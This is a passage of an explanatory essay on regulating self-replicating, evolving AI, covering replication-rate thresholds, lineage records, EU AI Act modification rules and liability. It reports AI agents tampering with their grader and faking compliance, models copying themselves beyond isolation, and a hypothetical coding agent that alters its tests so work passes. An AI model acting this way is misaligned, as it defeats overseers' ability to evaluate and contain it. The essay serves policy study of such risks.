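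where b is the number of successful copies that each running copy makes per day, and T is the average number of days before someone removes it. If a program makes 0.4 successful copies a day and lasts five days, R is 2, so each copy leaves two others and the population grows. Halving both figures, to 0.2 copies a day and 2.5 days, gives 0.5, and the population shrinks. Halving only one of them gives exactly 1, which would just keep the numbers level.

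If copies have the same chance of removal every day, the population doubles about every three and a half days in the first case and halves about as often in the second. Control can work without being perfect. A thousand copies with an R of 0.5 would make about a thousand more, in ever smaller generations, before dying out.

Passwords and security updates lower b, while quick detection and owners who switch machines off lower T. A regulator can combine modest improvements in both without understanding the model's goals.

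### What would have to be measured

Setting a threshold for R requires deciding what counts as a copy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in September 2026. If each agent counted as a copy, ordinary business use would exceed any useful limit. If only copies made without approval count, the regulator has to know who approved what. The regulator also has to decide whether a new agent with the same instructions but different weights is a copy.

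The removal time is harder to measure, because the copies that last longest are often the ones nobody has found. Suppose investigators find nine copies that each lasted two days, but miss a tenth that stays hidden for 100 days. The average for the copies they found is 2 days, but the average for all ten is 11.8. If each copy makes 0.2 new copies a day, the investigators would calculate an R of 0.4 and expect the outbreak to end, although the true R was about 2.4.

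One or two escapes that come to nothing are weak evidence of safety. With an R of 2 and the same chance of removal every day, a single escaped copy has an even chance of leaving no lasting lineage, because someone may remove it before it makes a copy. With ten escaped copies, the chance that all their lineages die out is only about one in a thousand.

R also depends on the surroundings. The same model might have an R of 5 among devices without passwords and 0.1 on a well-run company network. Laboratory tests can estimate R before release, but they rely on guesses about real conditions, and R can be measured on real networks only after a program has spread. R does not measure speed either. A program that makes 0.4 copies an hour and lasts five hours also has an R of 2, but it doubles every three and a half hours instead of every three and a half days. A workable rule would therefore have to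 limit the growth rate as well, and rely on rough estimates.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest limits that don't require such estimates, including a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves unsupervised. These limits are easier to check at a company that cooperates, but they don't measure how bad an existing outbreak is.

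### Biosafety levels, a registry and sandboxes

Ulrich also proposes tiered "digital biosafety levels". Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four levels, from an open bench for harmless bacteria to sealed rooms and pressurised suits for viruses such as Ebola. A digital version might let anyone run organisms like Ray's on an ordinary computer but require an isolated network for an agent that can find its own hardware. Anthropic has already modelled its framework's "AI Safety Levels" on the laboratory system.

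The levels suit research well, since experimenters who breed self-copying agents would know in advance what precautions they need. But an agent's danger can change in a minute when someone gives it a new tool, whereas a microbe's changes slowly, so a level would have to apply to the whole set-up, including the tools and network access.

Another of his proposals is a public registry of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code. Security researchers already list flaws in ordinary software, so that users of an affected version know to update. Code that rewrites itself may have no stable version to list. An entry might be out of date within hours, or the flaw might survive in descendants that look quite different. Public entries would also help anyone who wanted to exploit the flaws, possibly including other agents. Registries of ordinary flaws reduce this risk by giving the maker time to fix a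 problem before publication, but that assumes the maker can still reach all the copies.

The last proposal, adaptive regulatory sandboxes, would let companies try new systems under supervision, with rules that change as evidence comes in. The EU's AI Act already provides for sandboxes, though not specifically for software that evolves. Sandboxes could give regulators early estimates of b and T, which they otherwise lack. But systems might come to behave well only in the sandbox, as Charles Ofria's organisms did in his test.

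### The demand for complete control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want something much stricter than a threshold. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their main recommendation is to keep the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete". The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists more specific measures from their paper, including licences, audits, release in stages, and human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself.

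Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle. In their reply to Boudry, they quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". They then argue that when the collapse of society is among the possible outcomes, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts consider possible. This goes further than the declaration, which covers only cost-effective measures. Requiring approval before an agent copies itself to a new machine would cost little and is easy to justify on their reasoning. Absolute control over all AI reproduction would require surveillance of a great many private computers and would give enormous power to whoever held that control.

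The demand is also in tension with their own warning about resistance. If any imperfect control selects most strongly for escape, and no control is perfect, the warning might seem to be a reason not to try. But the example of antibiotics suggests that imperfect control can still be worthwhile. Bacteria evolve resistance to them, yet the drugs have saved many lives, and doctors slow resistance by treating infections early and aggressively, sometimes with several drugs at once.

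How much resistance to expect depends on how many copies there are and how often they differ. Suppose a thousand copies are loose, and one new copy in 10,000 happens to have a trait that raises its R to 2 despite the controls.

| R of ordinary copies under control | New copies before they die out | Chance that a resistant lineage takes hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,000 | about 5% |
| 0.9 | about 9,000 | about 36% |

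Both imperfect controls would eventually eliminate the ordinary copies, but resistance has many more chances to appear under the weaker one. Even the stronger one would almost certainly fail if it began only when a million copies were loose. Combining independent barriers also helps. If one copy in 1,000 can get past each of two barriers, only one in a million can get past both, unless the same trick works on both.

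### When the copies are exact

Resistance of this kind cannot arise among exact copies of a weights file if nothing else varies. In that case, a population with an R of 0.5 will die out, however large it is. Exact copies also share their weaknesses, so a detection method that works on one should work on all of them. Lo and Zhao similarly argue that AI instances with the same weights and infrastructure are likely to fail together.

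This supports the nanotechnologists' second safeguard. A replicator that cannot change is far easier to control than one that can, even if both spread equally fast.

But exact copying does not prevent selection among variants that already exist. Suppose 990 escaped copies are of one model, with an R of 0.5, and ten are of another, with an R of 2. After some weeks, the second model would probably be the only one left, even though no copy had changed. Antibiotics select for a resistant strain in the same way when it is present from the start. New differences can also come from an agent's notes or code, or from someone who fine-tunes a captured copy to avoid detection. The antibiotic comparison therefore applies more to agents than to weights, and most of all to agents that people keep improving.

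Lo and Zhao model AI lineages that either use some of their resources to help people or use everything for their own replication. They find that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties have to be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour, but not so strong that lineages gain more from evading control or faking compliance than from genuinely helping.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Without penalties, an openly self-directed system leaves 10 copies, a helpful one leaves 7, and one that devotes some of its resources to fooling the evaluator leaves 6. The evaluator flags 80% of the openly self-directed systems and mistakenly flags 20% of the helpful ones, but it never flags the deceptive ones.

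| Share of its copies that a flagged system loses | Self-directed | Helpful | Fools the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 100% | 2 | 5.6 | 6 |

Only the middle penalty favours the helpful systems. The total penalty backfires because the evaluator's mistakes affect helpful systems, not deceptive ones. Better evaluation would solve this problem, but harsher penalties make it worse. Lo and Zhao cite a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. This was not evolution, because the grading did not determine which agents reproduced, but the agents' behaviour makes it hard to count on a perfect evaluator.

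Their model also suggests that helpful behaviour gradually erodes if regulators lift the restrictions and nothing else rewards helping people. However, it gives a reason to keep AI systems dependent on people to restart them after failures. Under its assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself declines when people do, and so cannot drive them to extinction. This protection holds even if the AI is not well behaved.

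### After the weights are public

Every proposal for central control assumes that some central body can control copying. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy the file to a private disk and run it without asking. If a website deletes its copy, the others remain. Müller and colleagues' "absolute and complete" control is therefore already impossible for models that people have downloaded, including GLM-5.2, the model that completed the whole copying cycle in Anthropic's test.

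A rule can still apply before publication. A developer could test whether a model can replicate, as it would for a model it kept to itself, and withhold the weights if the model can. The test has to allow for later changes, since other people may remove safeguards or add tools. Publishing weights is irreversible, whereas a company that offers a model through its own servers can later withdraw it. Withholding weights deprives outside researchers of a way to study models and find faults in them, and it denies the model to people who would never misuse it. It also works only if developers in other countries follow similar rules.

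Once a model's weights are public, the only remaining control is over the machines that run it. Cloud companies can check who rents large amounts of computing power, and can shut down an agent that stops paying or attacks other customers. These measures would limit large models. For models small enough to run on household devices, the most useful rules may be ones that lawmakers wrote to stop ordinary hackers. Since April 2024, for example, Britain has banned the sale of connected consumer devices that all share the same default password. Such a rule lowers b for every program that spreads by guessing default passwords, whoever released it and whether or not it evolves.

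## Governing what is inherited and what is rewarded

Limits on copying keep numbers down without changing what the copies are like, so regulators could also try to influence which traits pass from one version of an AI system to the next and which versions people keep. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose both in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. They want to "treat model variants as genetic material" and to change selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages.

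### Pedigrees for models

According to The Brighter Side of News, the first proposal means tracing where adapters and merged models come from and reviewing them. An adapter is like a gene in one respect, because it does nothing until it is combined with a base model. An adapter that is harmless with one base model might be harmful with another, so reviewers would have to test the combination.

Hugging Face had at least 1.86 million models when Laufer and colleagues studied it, too many to test them all. Spending one hour on each would keep about a thousand people busy for a year.

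Rana and Singh, two health researchers in India, suggest a way to narrow the task. They argue that breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to govern differently unless regulators have measurable thresholds. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would look at the whole system around a model and check for five properties:

- It can replicate or create new instances by itself.
- Changes to its prompts, memory, tools, adapters, code or policies persist and can be inherited.
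- It has a source of variation, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, user engagement, sales or success at evading controls.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a browser, cloud computing or a robot.

Developers of "high-impact" agents would have to keep lineage records of all inherited parts, including the reward models that score an AI's output during training. Besides the bans on acquiring cloud computing and on unsupervised self-deployment, release would require each variant to carry a revocable signature and run in a closed environment, with an independent log of its risky actions. Developers would also have to run shutdown tests, set in advance, to check that the agent still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions.

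### An imagined coding agent

Suppose a company rents out 1,000 copies of a coding agent, one to each customer. Each copy keeps notes on its work and can edit the small programs it uses as tools. Customers decide every month whether to renew, and when one leaves, the company starts a new copy for a new customer.

| Property | Does the agent have it? | What a regulator would record |
|---|---|---|
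| Creates new instances by itself | No, the company's sales software starts them | Who or what started each copy, and when |
| Heritable changes | Only if new copies receive an older copy's notes and tools | Each copy's parent and what it passed on |
| Variation | Yes, it edits its tools and adds notes | Each edit, and whether a person approved it |
| Selection | Yes, customers renew the copies they like | Renewal rates for each variant |
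| Access to its surroundings | Yes, it runs commands on customers' machines | Its permissions and a log of risky commands |

The choice in the second row determines whether the agents evolve. Suppose ten of them edit their testing tool to skip slow tests. They finish sooner, and 90% of their customers renew each month, compared with 70% for the others. If the company makes each new copy from a randomly chosen agent that a customer has just renewed, more than half of all the agents will have the edit by month 19. If it makes each new copy from the original instead, only one or two of the ten will remain by then. New copies could still make the same edit independently, but none would inherit it.

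These agents never copy themselves, so they lack the first property, but they can still evolve. Rana and Singh do not specify how many of the five properties should trigger controls, and a regulator who required all five would miss these agents.

Lineage records would show that the 500 or so agents with the faulty tool descended from ten, and the company could then revoke those variants. A digital signature is a code that shows who approved a file and stops matching if the file changes, so computers that check signatures can refuse to run a revoked or altered agent. But this agent constantly alters itself, so each edit would need a new signature. The signature would guarantee nothing if software added it automatically, and the agent would be much less useful if a person had to sign every edit. A reasonable compromise would let an agent edit its own tools for one customer without approval,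 but require a person to sign the edits before another customer's copy could inherit them.

Records of files also miss some lines of descent. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as one way a model can have descendants. A distilled model may contain none of its parent's files. Agents can also pick up habits by reading one another's work, as those in Vaid's experiments did. No regulator could record everything that an agent with internet access reads.

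### What keeps a system going

AI systems usually stop running because somebody stops paying for them. Developers compare new versions using benchmarks and by asking users. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes three ways of involving users. Developers put unreleased versions on public comparison sites such as LMArena, show them privately to selected business customers, or run A/B tests, in which some users randomly receive answers from the new version.

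Lo and Zhao point out that the money and attention a model family attracts can support more instances of it. Long procurement contracts can have the same effect, since a hospital group or government that signs one for five years keeps the product going whether or not its staff like it.

These methods can detect very small advantages. In 10,000 comparisons between two equally good versions, chance alone would rarely move the result more than one percentage point from 50%. A version that wins 52% is therefore an improvement in the sense that users prefer it, but the test does not show why they do. If the extra two points come from flattery or from hiding uncertainty, the company will release a more flattering or less candid model without anyone having chosen that trait.

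Harris (2026) showed that deception can spread if it raises fitness without reducing capability, and Müller and colleagues want to remove that advantage by routinely testing for deception. Suppose a deceptive agent leaves 1.2 copies for every one that an honest agent leaves. If tests remove one in six deceptive agents before they are copied, the advantage disappears, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. But if tests catch a subtler variant only one time in 20, it still leaves 1.14 copies for every honest one and spreads.

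Lineage records would help inspectors find an inherited trait that a test usually misses. If 20 closely related agents share the trait and each has an independent 5% chance of failing the test, the chance that at least one fails is about 64%. Inspectors who then examined all of that agent's relatives would be much more likely to find the trait in them than inspectors who removed only the agent they caught. The relatives would need a different and more thorough test, because most of them would pass the same one again.

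Buyers could also change when they judge a system. A customer who rates a coding agent on the day it finishes rewards speed and confident reports. One who decides whether to renew after using the code for six months also rewards the absence of hidden faults, so an agent that skipped the slow tests would lose customers. Large public buyers could write such delays into their contracts. But good new systems would also have to wait to be judged, and faults that take years to appear would still be missed.

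### Rules written for one system at a time

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed rules on changes after release. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or help run critical infrastructure, and will take effect in late 2027 or 2028. A developer must assess such a system before selling it and monitor it afterwards. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

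Systems that keep learning are an exception. Changes that the developer described in the first assessment do not count as substantial as long as they stay within the limits set there. This is sensible for a system that slowly adjusts to new data, but it gives developers a reason to describe the expected changes broadly. CERRE notes that developers have a strategic choice about how much to cover.

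Small changes can also add up. If a system's error rate grows by 3% of its current value every month, it doubles in two years, even though no single update looks serious. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would raise compliance costs.

For general-purpose models, EU rules depend on who makes the change. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that later versions by the original developer count as the same model, however much it trains them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification.

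The Commission chose this high threshold so that most people could adapt models without much paperwork. But a short fine-tuning run can change a model's behaviour a great deal while using little computing power. The threshold also ignores the computing power used in earlier modifications. If 40 people modified a model in turn, about as many as in the deepest lineages on Hugging Face, and each used 1% of the original computing power, together they would use more than a third of it, but none of them would become a provider.

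Developers of freely shared models, which anyone can modify, are also exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Providers of models that pose this risk must also report serious incidents. A report on a faulty model would be more useful if it named related models, but the Act does not appear to require someone who modifies a high-risk system even to tell its original developer about the change, so nobody is in a position to trace how the models are related.

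Rana and Singh argue that existing frameworks do not detect when a single AI system turns into a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection. The imagined coding agent supports their argument. Writing ordinary software is not a high-risk use, so the rules on substantial modification would not apply to most of its work. Even if they did, an assessment of one copy would not show that the faulty testing tool had spread from 1% of copies to more than half. A regulator would need to know how many copies of each variant were running and which variants were becoming more common.

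### Who answers for a descendant

The law has to specify whether the original developer, the modifier, the host or the user is responsible for preventing harm from a modified system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the AI Act's rule as it stood in July 2026. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, sells it under their own name or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer is no longer the provider of that particular system, but still has to supply documentation, disclose known faults and give access for testing, unless it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

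The rule works well when somebody makes a deliberate choice. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, then also uses it to assess employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. The retailer would probably go from being a user to being the provider. In another, a company gives its whole staff a general-purpose assistant, and people in the personnel department start using it to summarise and compare applicants' CVs. It is less clear whether anyone has changed the assistant's purpose. In a third, an agent enters a high-risk area by itself while pursuing a broader task, so no person chose the new purpose.

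The Act is less explicit about general-purpose models. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible after someone fine-tunes one. The one-third threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding.

A host that only stores or runs somebody else's modified system does not become its provider under Article 25. It seems fair not to blame the host, which may know nothing about the change. But the host can often stop the system faster than anyone else. A duty to shut down a revoked variant on request would use that speed without making the host responsible for every fault.

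The hardest cases are those in which every party followed the rules. CERRE describes a hospital that uses several AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery and raises the alarm earlier for those the first system rated high-risk. The company that makes the first system then releases an update that rates elderly patients more accurately. It had announced this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification.

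Suppose the update moves 50 of every 1,000 patients from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. The ward system now waits longer before sounding the alarm for those 50 patients. Because its makers tuned it for the old ratings, it may miss some patients it would have caught before. The first company has improved its product, the second has changed nothing, and the hospital may not know that anything needs checking.

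The hospital is best placed to test the combination because it connected the systems and can see all of them, but it needs to know about the update beforehand. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components. However, the makers of two products that exchange data inside a hospital may not have that relationship, and CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify each other of changes.

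Selection can spread a fault in much the same way. In the coding agent example, the agents made the harmful edit, customers preferred the result, and the company's software copied it. No person chose to skip the tests. The company should still answer for the fault, because it chose to breed new agents from popular ones and could have changed that rule at any time. On this principle, whoever runs the selection is responsible for what it foreseeably favours.

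The principle helps little when nobody runs the selection. If 40 strangers modify a model in turn and its behaviour slowly worsens, the last of them may have made a harmless change to a system that was already dangerous. Making the original developer liable for all descendants would put the burden on someone who can pay, but few developers would then publish weights. Making each modifier liable only for their own change is fairer, but it may leave nobody responsible for the combined effect. Compensation is a separate matter from duties to regulators. An injured person who sues would want to show which ancestor introduced the fault, which could be impossible without lineage records.

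### Acting before proof

These measures have costs, and the evidence for the danger is incomplete, but Müller and colleagues consider the incomplete evidence a reason to act early. They argue that no one can be confident about how much time is left, because AI companies disclose too little and progress may accelerate itself. By the time the danger is plainly imminent, it may be too late to regulate. They add that Hendrycks, who came to the subject from AI research, also wants immediate regulation, though his agreement is weaker support than it seems because they draw on his paper.

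Boudry objects that the precautionary principle focuses on the harm a technology might do and tends to leave out the harm of going without it. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He also blames a ban on Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of dangerous blood clots, although by his account it prevented more clots than it caused.

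In those cases, people could compare the benefits with the harms, at least roughly. For evolvable AI, neither side has figures for the benefits or the harms. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much harm as a precaution, the precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. But nobody can measure a change that small, and almost any precaution would pass this test if its supporters imagined a large enough disaster. The same reasoning could justify opposing a precaution, for example because central control over AI might help a dictator.

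Boudry concedes that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, a view he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who otherwise criticizes the precautionary principle. But he questions whose warnings should count, because people who understand machine learning may not understand what it takes for something to have goals of its own. He considers that a question for psychologists and biologists as well.

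The two sides agree on one measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Boudry endorses it because he expects a few million generations of competition to produce something harmful. The ban would sacrifice little, since very few legitimate products need to copy themselves onto strangers' computers. He noted in Quillette that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, in centuries of trying. That record is a strong argument for stopping a replicator before it spreads.

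However, a ban on release would not prevent accidents. When several models entered outside companies' systems in 2026, the testers had believed the models were isolated.

Lineage records are also worth keeping before the danger is proven, at least for widely used agents. They require some paperwork, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them years later. Boudry's objection is stronger against absolute control over all AI reproduction. He expects obedient AIs to hunt feral ones, so a rule that held back the obedient ones could make an outbreak worse.

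### What may be owed to digital organisms

Destroying some digital organisms could wrong them if they had interests of their own, though this debate has so far treated escaped AI as a pest. In *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024) ask when artificial life would deserve moral consideration for its own sake.

Whether an artificial being matters morally depends on the moral theory. Utilitarians usually ask whether it can feel pleasure or pain, and would count its interests accordingly. Other philosophers ask whether it has rights, or whether its life can go well or badly. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel doubt that the material it is made of should decide its moral status. They also report deep disagreement about consciousness, with some theories allowing that artificial systems might already be conscious and others implying that they never will be.

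Witkowski and Schwitzgebel also take seriously the idea that life has value without consciousness. People kill bacteria with antibiotics without regret, but they would be more reluctant to destroy microbes found on another planet. Scientists would want to study the microbes, but people might also value them as a unique and remarkable form of life. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel suggest that researchers might one day create artificial organisms or ecosystems equally worth preserving.

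People who create artificial beings may owe them more than a stranger would. Parents have special duties partly because they brought their children into existence, and pet owners because they made an animal dependent on them. Artificial beings likewise do not consent to being vulnerable. But a special duty to one being does not cancel duties to everyone else, just as someone who owes a dangerous dog care still has to keep it behind a fence.

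How far such duties conflict with deletion depends on their basis. If a form of life matters because it is unique, deleting a million copies and keeping one file would lose very little. If suffering matters, a painless deletion might do less harm than keeping a being confined in bad conditions. If each individual has a right to continue, every deletion could be a separate wrong, though Witkowski and Schwitzgebel note that theories of individual rights may be hard to apply to beings that can merge and divide. Each instance of software might be less valuable because it is easy to copy. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel find this idea troubling because people might extend it to humans they regard as replaceable.

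Copying also makes it hard to add up moral claims. If each running copy counted for a thousandth as much as a person, an outbreak of a million copies would count for as much as a thousand people, and the organisms that multiplied fastest would have the strongest claim to be left alone. Recognising their interests would therefore be a reason to control their reproduction more carefully, since each new copy might have a claim of its own.

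Witkowski and Schwitzgebel recommend that designers avoid making AIs when it is unclear whether they would deserve consideration similar to that of human beings, and that they design systems so that people respond to them with the right amount of concern. Both policies assume that a designer decides what the system is like. In an evolving population, however, later generations could develop morally important traits that nobody intended. Selection might also favour copies that only appeared to suffer, just as it might favour robots with charming movements.

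These policies are easiest to follow before anything starts to replicate, when moral and safety reasons both favor caution. After an escape, the least destructive response might be to shut down the running copies and keep one in a secure archive. That would preserve the organism's form, but somebody could later release it. Governments have faced a similar choice with smallpox. Two laboratories still hold the virus, though for research rather than for its own sake, and countries have argued for decades about whether to destroy it.
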